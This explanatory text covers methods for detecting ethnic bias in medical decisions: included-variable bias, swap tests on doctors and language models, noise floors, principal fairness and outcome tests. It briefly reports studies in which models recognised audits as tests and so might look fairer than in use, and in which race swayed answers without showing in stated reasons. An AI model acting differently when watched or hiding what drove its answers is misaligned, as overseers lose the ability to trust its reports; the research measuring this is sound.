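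Health records contain many variables that ethnicity affects. In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) treat the number of visits a patient makes each year as a confounder, because it partly reflects access to care and trust in doctors. But patients may distrust doctors because of how doctors have treated their ethnic group, so ethnicity may itself affect the number of visits. Kashyap and colleagues also point out that ethnicity could affect most clinical variables, so researchers can't simply build a model from the variables that ethnicity doesn't affect.

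Some researchers let an algorithm infer the causal diagram from the data. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) applies several such algorithms to heart failure data and recalculates the path-specific effects under each diagram. This is a sensible check, but the algorithms could agree and still be wrong about a variable like insurance.

For estimating the direct effect of perceived ethnicity on a decision, it matters whether the variable was settled before the doctor perceived the patient's ethnicity, and the label matters little. The label becomes important for explaining the rest of the gap or deciding whether it is fair.

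### When adjustment hides unequal care

Suppose doctors refer 60% of patients with private insurance to a specialist and 40% of patients with Medicaid, regardless of ethnicity. If 80% of White patients and 50% of equally ill Black patients have private insurance, the referral rates are 56% and 50%. Adjusting for insurance removes this 6-point gap but, as with the man with chest pain, changes the question. The adjusted comparison correctly shows that the doctors didn't respond to ethnicity, but it leaves out the unequal care that equally ill patients received because of their insurance, which has nothing to do with how much they need a specialist.

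Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this included-variable bias, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Their main example is a 1971 US Supreme Court case about the Duke Power Company, which required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most of the company's Black employees, and the Court found that it had little relation to job performance. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have made the racial disparity look smaller, even though the diploma rule produced it.

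Included-variable bias can also hide deliberate discrimination. US lenders used to refuse mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. Jung and colleagues note that an analysis that adjusted for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because the lenders discriminated by neighbourhood. A doctor could similarly use insurance or an address as a pretext, and a learned policy that took these as inputs would show no adjusted gap.

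Leaving out every variable of this kind isn't safe either. An address may tell a doctor something useful, for example that a patient lives too far away to return for daily injections. As a compromise, Ayres proposed including such variables but limiting their influence to what researchers can justify. Jung and colleagues reply that specific limits are hard to determine and defend. This seems right for medicine, because doctors often disagree about how much an address or a patient's circumstances should matter.

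Which hospital a patient goes to raises the same problem on a larger scale. If Black patients more often go to a hospital that rarely offers a treatment, adjusting for hospital compares patients only with others at the same hospital. This is appropriate for judging the doctors there, who can't offer what the hospital doesn't have. But it leaves out the inequality between hospitals, which may be the larger problem and may itself result from segregated housing.

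Socioeconomic position is difficult to adjust for even when researchers agree that they should. In *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018) explain that racial minorities in the US have only a fraction of the wealth of White people with the same income. Researchers who adjust only for income may therefore mistake the effect of the remaining economic differences for an effect of ethnicity. The review also describes a study of new mothers in California in which the statistical significance of racial differences depended on whether researchers used income or education, and even on how they grouped incomes. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues found that of 515 recent articles in one leading journal that adjusted for race or socioeconomic position, only about a third explained why.

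Adjusting for language can hide part of an ethnic gap in treatment. Adams, Ziegler and colleagues (2024), in *A health equity monitoring framework based on process mining*, studied 10,632 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV, about a tenth of whom didn't speak English. Among patients who had the same sequence of treatments, those who didn't speak English waited longer for ventilation, although they were about as ill on admission. Only about a third of them were White, compared with 72% of the English speakers, so the delay could contribute to an ethnic gap, and adjusting for language would remove that contribution.

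Part of the delay might be reasonable, if doctors needed time to explain the procedure and get consent through an interpreter. But a hospital that saw only the gap adjusted for language wouldn't know there was a delay to investigate. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the gap with and without language in the model, and explaining what each figure measures.

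## Experiments that change only the patient's stated ethnicity

In a swap test, researchers write a fictional patient case, make copies that differ only in the patient's stated ethnicity, and ask doctors or a model how to treat each one. This shows whether changing only the ethnicity changes the recommended treatment, which hospital records can't show.

### What a swap test settles

Suppose 400 doctors read about the same man with chest pain, and a coin toss determines whether each doctor's copy describes him as Black or White. The doctors know only what is on the page, so no unrecorded bedside sign can explain a difference between the two groups' decisions. The coin toss also makes the two groups of doctors alike on average. Subset ignorability, which researchers must assume when they use hospital records, therefore holds by design. Overlap also holds by design because every case exists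 in both versions.

Each doctor usually reads only one version of a case, because a doctor who read both might guess the study's purpose. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can give it both versions of every case.

Changing the patient's stated ethnicity changes what readers infer from the rest of the text, even when that text stays the same. A doctor who reads that a patient with bone pain is Black may think of sickle cell disease. Whether that inference counts as part of the effect of ethnicity depends on which effect the researchers want to measure. The result may also depend on how they signal ethnicity and on whether their cases resemble real ones. Doctors may also treat real patients differently from how they answer on a form, for example at the end of a night shift.

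### Doctors and invented patients

In 1999, Kevin Schulman and colleagues published an experiment with 720 primary care doctors at medical conferences. Each doctor watched a recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The actors, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70), followed the same scripts. The odds that a doctor would refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, a test for blocked heart arteries, were 40% lower for Black patients than for White patients. News reports took this to mean that Black patients were 40% less likely to be referred.

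Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch corrected this later the same year. Doctors had referred 90.6% of White men, of White women and of Black men, but 78.8% of Black women. Overall, they referred 84.7% of Black patients and 90.6% of White patients, so Black patients were only about 6.5% less likely to be referred. Comparing odds exaggerates such a difference when doctors refer nearly everyone, because odds divide the patients referred by the few who weren't. The odds of referral were 5.5 for Black patients (84.7 ÷ 15.3) and 9.6 for White patients (90.6 ÷ 9.4). Only two actors played the Black women, who accounted for the whole gap, so it may partly reflect how those two people came across.

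In 2016, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues studied whether false beliefs about biological differences could help explain racial bias in pain treatment. They gave 222 White medical students and residents two cases, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient, and asked them about false claims, such as that Black people have thicker skin. About half endorsed at least one. Those who believed more of the claims rated the Black patient's pain lower than the White patient's and recommended less suitable treatment for the Black patient. Those who believed few of them tended to rate the Black patient's pain slightly higher, so an average over all the trainees would have hidden the pattern. The experiment varied the patient's race but not the trainees' beliefs, so some other difference between the two groups of trainees could explain the result.

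In 2018, Ivy Maina and colleagues reviewed studies that gave health workers the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with good and bad words. Most of the studies found an unconscious preference for White people. But of 14 studies that compared test scores with workers' responses to written or simulated patients, six found a significant link and eight did not.

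Critics conclude that the evidence for unconscious bias altering medical decisions is thin. A 2019 meta-analysis of nearly 500 studies by Patrick Forscher and colleagues supports them. Procedures that changed people's scores on tests of unconscious bias did not produce matching changes in behaviour. But the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek argued in 2015 that even small effects matter when they recur over many decisions. Maina's review also covered seven studies of real consultations, and in all seven, clinicians with stronger measured bias communicated worse with patients.

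The critics seem to be right that a doctor's test score is poor evidence about that doctor's decisions, but their objection applies to only one explanation of unequal treatment. A swap test measures whether decisions change with the patient's ethnicity, regardless of whether the cause is unconscious bias, open prejudice or a false belief about skin.

### A very large test of language models

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a far larger swap test, which ran nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases. They gave each case 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental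 health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ than for the comparison group. The pattern remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

Grouping these patients together hides how much smaller the effects of ethnicity were. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 500 cases and gives more detail. Across all nine models, labelling a patient Black or Native American raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were also somewhat more likely to recommend admission for Black, Arab and Middle Eastern patients. The largest effects were in mental health assessment, where recommendations increased significantly overall for unhoused, gay, bisexual and transgender patients, but not for any ethnic group. GPT-4o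 recommended an assessment 73% more often for unhoused patients than for patients with no label. Income mainly affected tests, with more advanced scans for rich patients and fewer for poor ones.

The models recommended slightly more care for Black patients, so the ethnic differences don't look like a copy of undertreatment in hospitals. They are also hard to attribute to ethnicity, because the labelled cases were compared with a case that had no label. A case labelled "Black" differs from that one both in ethnicity and in having a label.

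The 2024 version did not check how much the answers varied when a model received the same case twice. For the published version, the researchers ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. But this doesn't show that individual answers were stable, because a model could recommend intensive care for ten of the 100 patients in every run and still choose a different ten each time.

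### The noise floor

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question may get different answers. The noise floor is how often the answer changes when an identical case is run again.

Suppose a model changes its answer in 9% of cases when researchers rerun them unchanged, and in 10% when they change the patient's stated ethnicity from White to Black. In 200 cases, that is 18 changes without the swap and 20 with it. The two extra changes could easily be chance, so the 10% is weak evidence that the model responds to ethnicity. A researcher who never reran the unchanged cases might report all 20 as signs of bias.

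*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the floor, or how often a decision differs between runs of the same case, for AI agents that made a series of decisions about 16 invented patients. The researchers ran each case ten times with their main model, which the software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, and a decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The floor was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, perhaps because the researchers gave no criteria for that decision. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

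Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero doesn't always stop its answers from varying at random. It removed this variation for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer and most of it for the fourth. A model they reached over the internet still changed some of its answers.

A swap that changes answers no more often than a rerun isn't evidence of fairness either. Let p₀ be the probability that a model treats the White version of a patient, and p₁ the probability that it treats the Black version. Two runs of the White version disagree with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀), which is the floor for that version, and likewise for the Black version. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

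chance of a change after the swap = average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)².

If the model recommends treatment for the White patient 50% of the time and for the Black patient 40% of the time, the floors, or how often rerunning the same case changes the answer, are 50% and 48%. Swapping the ethnicity changes the answer 50% of the time, which is the average of the floors (49%) plus the square of the 10-point gap (1%). The swap therefore changes the answer exactly as often as rerunning the White patient's case, although the Black patient is 10 percentage points less likely to get treatment.

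Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing which way the answers change. Suppose that in 18 of the 20 changed cases the model treated the White patient but not the Black patient, and in the other two the reverse. If ethnicity made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur about four times in 10,000. A split of ten and ten would not be evidence of an average effect, although the model could still favour White patients in some kinds of case and Black patients in others.

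### Pain, opioids and 24 versions of the test

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran a swap test in which models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of four races (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), and the researchers compared the other seven versions with the White man. They used six cases that they had drafted with a language model and 50 from Q-Pain, a collection that a clinician wrote for testing bias. In November 2026 they tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Seven of these configurations received only the six drafted cases.

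They took several precautions that earlier tests had often left out, including pairing the random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so running both versions of a case with the same seed should remove some of the noise from the comparison. Pairing the seeds helped with many models, but made practically no difference in half of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed.

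Paired results also need a suitable noise floor, which is how often a model changes its decision when an identical case is rerun. Those reruns use different seeds, so the swaps compared with them should too. When race and sex were stated, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its opioid decision in 19.3% of different-seed swaps, compared with a floor of 17.9%. In same-seed swaps, it changed its decision 5.7% of the time.

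Young and Matthews also tested some cases with names in place of stated race and sex, using at least two names for each group. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the other patients' pain slightly higher than the White men's, but most of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than those of Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, the researchers might have reported the effect of his particular name as a racial difference.

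Finally, they corrected for having made 1,386 comparisons. If the models ignored race and sex, up to 69 of these could still fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. Only 25 did, and none remained significant after a correction across the whole study. A less strict correction, applied separately to each set of seven comparisons, left six significant differences. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the White man's or offered the Black patient opioids more often.

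The evidence from these cases is strong on pain ratings but weaker on opioids. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points, and the data ruled out differences of more than about a quarter of a point. For opioids, the researchers couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points with the six drafted cases. With the Q-Pain cases, they could show that most differences in offering an opioid were within 10 percentage points, but only 170 of 238 were clearly within 5.

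The Q-Pain cases are also a poor test of reluctance to prescribe. In all 50, the clinician recommended offering an opioid at the low dose, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. If a model offers nearly everyone an opioid, its offer rates can't differ much between groups. Cases in which doctors might reasonably disagree about giving an opioid would be more informative.

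The differences between configurations were much larger than those between patients. The table shows how often some configurations gave the high dose to the same White man when his race and sex were stated.

| Configuration | High opioid dose |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, compressed copy on a local computer | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B, fuller copy through an online service | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% |
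| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93% |

Changing the patient's race or sex shifted the high-dose rate by at most 10 percentage points in every configuration. Switching from one of these models to another could therefore change a hospital's treatment recommendations far more than changing a patient's ethnicity would. The two copies of Gemma also show that testing one configuration isn't enough to certify another, even if both use the same underlying model.

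### When any added label changes the answer

Two other tests from autumn 2026 found that models changed their answers more often, but much of the change probably had little to do with ethnicity. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. They ran 352 cases without any label, then added one fact at a time, such as the child's race. They first checked whether the models' answers were stable, and dropped one model that gave the same answer in all five runs for only 4% of the cases.

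For the model Qwen2.5-7B, adding the word "Black" changed 19% of the urgency levels. That sounds alarming, but adding "White" changed 16%.

| Label added | Level changed | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Hispanic | 15.6% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| Asian | 17.9% | 10.2% | 7.7% |

Both labels moved slightly more children to a less urgent level than to a more urgent one. The difference was 1.7 percentage points for "White" and 2.0 for "Black", so most of the effect came from adding any label at all. Measuring the effect of ethnicity requires comparing the labels with each other. Omar and colleagues could also have done this by comparing Black patients with White ones.

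Aljohani and colleagues also checked that a model whose answers rarely changed with race still responded to clinical information. Race labels changed the answers of a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained on triage cases less than 5% of the time. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the model chose a more urgent level in every case. This control is useful because a model that gave every patient the same answer would pass any swap test. But they instructed all the models to ignore race, so the results may not apply to a hospital that omits this instruction.

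Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a race and sex to the beginning of 150 medical exam questions and found that six models changed 20.3% of their answers. The models' answers were partly random, and although the researchers ran each question ten times, they did not compare the 20.3% with how often answers changed when the question stayed the same. Some of the additions also contradicted the question. One edited question described a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman", and a model changed its diagnosis. The 20.3% is therefore an upper limit on how often ethnicity or sex mattered in this test, and the true rate is probably much lower.

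### Names, labels and tests that models recognise

Researchers can signal ethnicity with a label, a name or a way of speaking, and the choice can change the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* that different cues for the same group changed language models' answers in only partly similar ways. The estimated gap between groups varied in size and direction depending on the cue, so the consistency condition fails.

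*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports larger differences with very explicit cues than with subtle ones, although one might expect labels to hide bias because developers train models to be careful when someone mentions race. Similarly, all six of Young and Matthews' surviving differences came from stated labels and none from names. They suspect that training has made models respond carefully to the word "Black", though they didn't test this.

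Explicit labels are also unusual in real notes. Only 4.3% of the hospital discharge summaries used in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* mentioned race. Notes contain many other clues to ethnicity, so a model that passes a test with labels or names could still respond to a patient's dialect, religion or address.

A model may also respond to the test itself. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The method could detect bias, because it picked up differences that the researchers had planted. But the models nearly always identified an obvious test as a test. They also favoured whichever candidate came first in a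 list, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect. If models show less bias when they identify a test, the results will make them look fairer than they are in a hospital.

### Changing race inside the model

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and alter how a model represents race internally. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* does this in the two Gemma 2 models where it found features that predict race. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the numbers inside a model as a combination of a few features from a set of about 16,000. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic. In each model, one feature responded strongly to phrases such as "African American". Both features also responded to mentions of cocaine, and the one in the smaller model responded to mentions of gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

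The researchers turned this feature up while the models processed summaries of 500 hospital stays and assessed whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The output usually identified the patient as Black, as the researchers had requested, but race never appeared in the reasons given for the answers, so a reviewer who relied on those reasons would have missed its influence.

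The intervention shows that the feature affects the model's judgments, but 51 and 80 points aren't estimates of what happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose how far to turn the feature up partly based on how many "yes" answers this produced. Because the feature also responds to violence and prison, turning it up may have made the patient seem more violent as well as Black. Race is therefore hard to separate from the things correlated with it inside the model too.

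Turning the feature off worked well in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. This fell to 64% when the researchers told the model to avoid stereotypes, and to 46% when they turned the feature off. But turning off all the race features they had found hardly changed the answers in more realistic tasks, such as deciding on pain relief or looking for signs of a disease in a patient's notes. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial difference in four of five tests. The researchers suggest that these tasks mix race with clinical concepts so thoroughly that removing one would damage the other.

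### From the model back to the doctors

A hospital that wants to know whether a model responds to ethnicity can run a swap test on its own cases, with the settings and instructions it plans to use. The result applies only to that model, not to doctors, even if the model learned medicine from what doctors wrote and did.

The models in Young and Matthews's study probably learned from much of the same medical writing, yet they gave the same patient a high opioid dose anywhere from 6% to 93% of the time, so they can't all accurately reflect what doctors do. Q-Pain found racial and gender differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2021, whereas most newer models show little or none on the same cases. Young and Matthews think the most likely reason is that developers now train models on people's feedback about the models' answers. That would change the models without any change in how doctors treat patients.

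The direction of a model's bias is also a poor guide to the direction of doctors' bias. Several models rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients', but Young and Matthews cite studies of US emergency departments which found that doctors were more likely to give opioids to White patients. A behaviour clone fitted to one hospital's decisions stays closer to that hospital's doctors, but a swap test on it can still mislead, as in the earlier example of doctors who treat by blood pressure alone. To run a swap test on doctors, researchers have to give them the cases directly.

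## Comparing patients who would benefit equally from treatment

Adjusted gaps and swap tests both compare patients with similar records, but these patients can differ in how much a treatment would help them. Doctors are supposed to treat the patients it would help, so some researchers compare patients who would benefit equally. This requires data on patients' outcomes after treatment, which a behaviour clone doesn't use.

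### Equal treatment rates at equal benefit

Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose that people whom a decision would affect in the same way should have the same chance of receiving it. The potential outcomes here are what would happen to the patient, not what the doctor would decide. Let Y(1) be the patient's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. If D is 1 for treated patients and A is ethnicity, principal fairness requires that

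P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), A) = P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1)).

If the outcome is survival, there are four kinds of patient: those who would survive with or without treatment, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. Doctors may treat these kinds at different rates, but within each kind they must treat every ethnic group at the same rate.

Treatment rates can differ between groups even when patients who would benefit equally are treated at the same rate. In an example by Imai and Jiang, a judge detains 50% of arrestees in one group and 44% in another. In both groups, the judge detains 80% of those who would commit a new crime whether detained or not, and 20% of those who never would. The first group is detained more often because a larger share of its members would commit a new crime either way.

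Principal fairness doesn't test whether ethnicity had a direct effect. Imai and Jiang describe a rule that selects everyone who scores at least 0.4 on a feature unrelated to how the decision would affect them. This rule fails because it selects 84% of one group and 36% of the other, even though it ignores race. A rule with a threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.4 for the second uses race, but it passes because it selects 36% of both. Like the first rule, the doctors who followed faulty oximeters would fail even though they ignored ethnicity, because they gave oxygen to a smaller share of the Black patients who needed it than of the White patients who did.

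The result also depends on which outcome researchers choose. A hospital could allocate a drug fairly with respect to survival but unfairly with respect to pain.

### Bypass surgery in New York

*Causal Fairness Assessment of Treatment Allocation with Electronic Health Records* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2022) applies principal fairness to patients with narrowed heart arteries. These patients can have bypass surgery, which routes blood around the narrowing, or a catheter procedure, which opens the artery from inside. Bypass surgery has better long-term results in most studies, but it costs more and requires a longer hospital stay.

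The study covered 21,213 patients at one New York medical centre, of whom 6,077 had a bypass and the rest had the catheter procedure. The bypass rate was 23.4% for the 3,304 patients recorded as Black or African American and 29.6% for everyone else. To compare patients who would respond in the same way, the researchers:

1. fitted a model to the bypass patients that predicts whether someone will have a heart attack within a year;
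2. fitted another to the catheter patients;
3. fitted a third model, which is a behaviour clone, to predict who gets a bypass;
4. used the first two models to estimate how likely each patient was to be of each kind, and averaged the clone's predictions for each kind and racial group.

The table gives the estimated bypass rates.

| Patient would have a heart attack within a year | Black patients | Other patients |
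|---|---|---|
| After neither procedure | 23.5% | 28.9% |
| Only after the catheter procedure | 15.4% | 22.7% |
| Only after a bypass | 26.0% | 27.2% |
| After both procedures | 26.6% | 35.3% |

Black patients had lower rates in every row, by 5 to 9 percentage points in three of them. The gap among patients who would have a heart attack only after a bypass was not distinguishable from zero.

These estimates came from models that included insurance and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Leaving both out changed each gap by about a point at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the many other features in the record carry much of the same information. Insurance could still contribute to the gap, because the method averages over each racial group's own mix of insurance. If doctors offer fewer bypasses to patients with Medicaid, and more Black patients have Medicaid, the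 gap includes that difference whether or not the model includes insurance.

Oddly, in both racial groups, the patients whom only a bypass would protect were the least likely to get one. The recorded heart attack rates, between 50% and 76% depending on race and procedure, are implausibly high. They may include the heart attacks that led to the procedure, in which case the labels for the four kinds of patient are wrong.

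Zhang and colleagues write that principal fairness isn't a judgment about clinicians' behaviour, because clinicians can't see potential outcomes either. Patients and their families also take part in these decisions. The study excluded the half of patients in the hospital's database whose race was missing.

### Two outcomes, only one of them seen

Nobody has both procedures at once, so researchers can't observe which kind of patient someone is. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two potential outcomes are independent given the recorded features. Under this assumption, if researchers already know those features, learning that a patient had a heart attack after a bypass doesn't help them predict how the patient would have fared after the catheter procedure.

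This is a strong assumption, because a frail patient may do badly after either procedure. Suppose patients with certain features have a 40% risk of a heart attack after a bypass and a 50% risk after the catheter procedure. If the two outcomes are independent, 50% × 60% = 30% of these patients would avoid a heart attack only if they had the bypass. If everyone who would have a heart attack after a bypass would also have one after the catheter procedure, that share would be only 10%. Both possibilities fit the same data, and data from more patients wouldn't help to choose between them.

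Imai and Jiang make the second kind of assumption, that the decision never causes the bad outcome it is meant to prevent. This may be plausible for detaining an arrestee, but it is rarely true of surgery. They also show how to check how much the results change as the assumption fails.

The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of procedure and the risk of a heart attack, so researchers who judge need by benefit still depend on what the record contains.

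### Whether treated patients benefit more

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test based on the patients who were treated. If doctors require a higher expected benefit before treating a Black patient, the Black patients they treat should benefit more. Researchers can check this without knowing everything the doctors knew. Such outcome tests are common in research on lending and policing, where the "benefit" is a repaid loan or a search that finds something illegal.

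A double standard changes the benefit to the marginal patient, the one whom doctors only just decide to treat. Researchers usually can't identify that patient, so they compare averages, which can mislead. Suppose a drug raises patients' chances of survival by different amounts:

| Gain in survival | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50 | 50 |
| 9 points | 0 | 50 |
| 14 points | 50 | 0 |

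If doctors treat everyone who would gain at least 5 points, all 200 patients get the drug. The average gain is 10 points for White patients and 7.5 for Black patients, so doctors seem to apply a lower standard to Black patients even though the standard is the same. If doctors instead raise the threshold to 8 points for Black patients only, just 50 Black patients get the drug. Their average gain is 9 points, still below the White average, so comparing averages again wrongly suggests a lower standard for Black patients. The double standard shows up in the smallest gain among treated patients, which is now 6 points for White patients and 9 for Black patients.

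Average outcomes include patients far above the treatment threshold, and the number of these patients and how much they benefit can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the threshold. This is called the problem of inframarginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows that even treatment rates and average outcomes together may not reveal which group faced the lower threshold. In its example, police search 71% of one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, and they search 64% of another group and find contraband in 44%. The same four numbers can arise whether police have a lower threshold for searching the first group or the second.

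*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) identifies a condition under which treatment rates and outcomes are reliable evidence when both point to the same conclusion. If a group is treated less often and its treated members do better, it must face a higher threshold, provided that its share of the people at each level of expected benefit either rises steadily or falls steadily as expected benefit increases. Gaebler and Goel found that this condition roughly held in data on lending, law school, bail and policing. In the example with the stricter standard for Black patients, treatment rates and outcomes point to different conclusions, so the combined test would miss the discrimination.

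The condition can fail when outcomes are easier to predict in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank applies one standard to everyone, yet the more predictable group gets fewer loans and repays a larger share of them. Doctors who understand some patients better than others could create the same pattern.

### Heart attack care in the 1990s

A lender can count a repaid loan as a success, but a patient who survives after treatment might have survived without it. Chandra and Staiger (2010), in *Identifying Provider Prejudice in Healthcare*, therefore estimated how much treatment raised survival. They used the records of 138,957 older Americans, 8,285 of them Black, who had heart attacks in 1994 and 1995. The treatment was reperfusion, which reopens the blocked artery, mostly with clot-dissolving drugs. Within 12 hours, 19% of White patients and 12% of Black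 patients received it.

To deal with inframarginality, they compared patients who had the same probability of treatment, given their records. Suppose two patients each have a 20% chance of treatment, but doctors demand 2 points more benefit from Black patients. The Black patient must then look 2 points more promising on paper to have the same 20% chance. In general,

average benefit among the treated = threshold for their group + g(I),

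where I determines the probability of treatment and g is the same function for both groups. At equal I, any difference in benefit is a difference in thresholds.

With the groups weighted to have the same probabilities of treatment, reperfusion raised White patients' 30-day survival by 1.3 percentage points. The benefit for Black patients was 2.0 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.4 points lower to 0.4 points higher. Prejudice would have made the benefit higher for Black patients, so Chandra and Staiger conclude that the data don't support it as an explanation for the treatment gap. They suggest that Black patients may have benefited less because they reached hospital later. 43% arrived within six hours of the start of chest pain, compared with 54% of White patients.

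The study's overall estimate of the benefit, 1.9 points, matches the result of nine randomised trials, which counts in its favour. But those trials don't confirm the difference between Black and White patients. The method allows for doctors acting on unrecorded signs of who will benefit, but it assumes they don't act on unrecorded signs of who would survive anyway.

The comparison also assumes that the signs doctors notice but don't record are equally informative for both groups. If doctors examine Black patients less carefully, they will be worse at picking out the ones who would benefit most. The benefit among treated Black patients will then be lower, which could hide prejudice. Chandra and Staiger tested for this by checking whether benefit rose less steeply with the probability of treatment among Black patients. They found no difference, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out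 that benefit among Black patients didn't rise at all.

### Prejudice, statistical discrimination and weaker communication

Balsa and McGuire (2003) describe how prejudice, clinical uncertainty and stereotypes can each lead to unequal care when a patient sees a doctor. A prejudiced doctor is less willing to treat patients from one group even when they would benefit as much as other patients. In statistical discrimination, a doctor with incomplete information uses a patient's ethnicity to estimate how likely a disease is or how well a treatment will work.

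Weaker communication can produce a gap even if the doctor has the same expectations of both groups. *Assessing Potential Sources of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Care*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's report *Unequal Treatment*, gives the example of a White man and a Latino man who describe identical symptoms. The doctor understands the Latino man less well and so relies more on what is typical for men of his age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the symptoms suggest a 40% risk of heart disease and the typical risk is 10%. If the doctor gives 80% of the weight to the White man's account and the rest to the typical risk, the estimate is 34%. If the Latino man's account gets only 40% of the weight, the estimate is 22%. A doctor who orders tests above 30% will test only the White man.

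Patients whom doctors understand poorly get care that matches their needs less well, but not always less care. The chapter points out that a psychiatrist who can't tell whether a patient is still suicidal may commit the patient to hospital to be safe. *Statistical discrimination in health care* (2001) adds that patients who benefit less because of this poor match may reasonably seek less care, so a gap in treatment could look like a difference in preferences.

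The table summarises what each test would usually detect with good data.

| Reason for unequal treatment | Swap test on written cases | Principal fairness | Outcome test at equal probability of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate statistical discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weaker communication | No | Yes | No, and may point the wrong way |
| False belief that a group benefits less | Yes | Yes | Yes |

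A swap test misses poorer communication between doctor and patient because a written case is equally clear whichever ethnicity it states. Principal fairness detects all four causes but doesn't distinguish them. Only the outcome test separates prejudice from accurate statistical discrimination, which matters because the remedies differ. Balsa, McGuire and Meredith (2005) argue that prejudiced doctors aren't acting in their patients' best interests, whereas doctors who respond to uncertainty are doing their best with the information they have. If the cause is miscommunication, they recommend improving how doctors communicate with patients.

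A learned policy can discriminate statistically too. If a policy that recommends treatment receives ethnicity as an input and learns to use it to predict benefit, changing a patient's recorded ethnicity may change the recommendation, even though nobody designed the policy to disfavour anyone.

### A doctor who is wrong about who benefits

Suppose a treatment would give a Black patient five more months of life, but the doctor believes it would give only three. The doctor treats anyone they expect to gain at least four months, so this patient is not treated. A doctor who estimated the benefit correctly but required a gain of six months for Black patients would make the same decision. No one could distinguish these two doctors using only data on treatments and outcomes.

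Chandra and Staiger count both doctors as prejudiced, because both withhold treatment from patients who would benefit as much as others who get it. Balsa and McGuire distinguish stereotypes from prejudice, and a doctor can hold a false belief without ill will. The difference matters to a hospital because evidence might change the first doctor's mind but not the second's. Both doctors respond to perceived ethnicity, so ethnicity directly affects the treatment they give.

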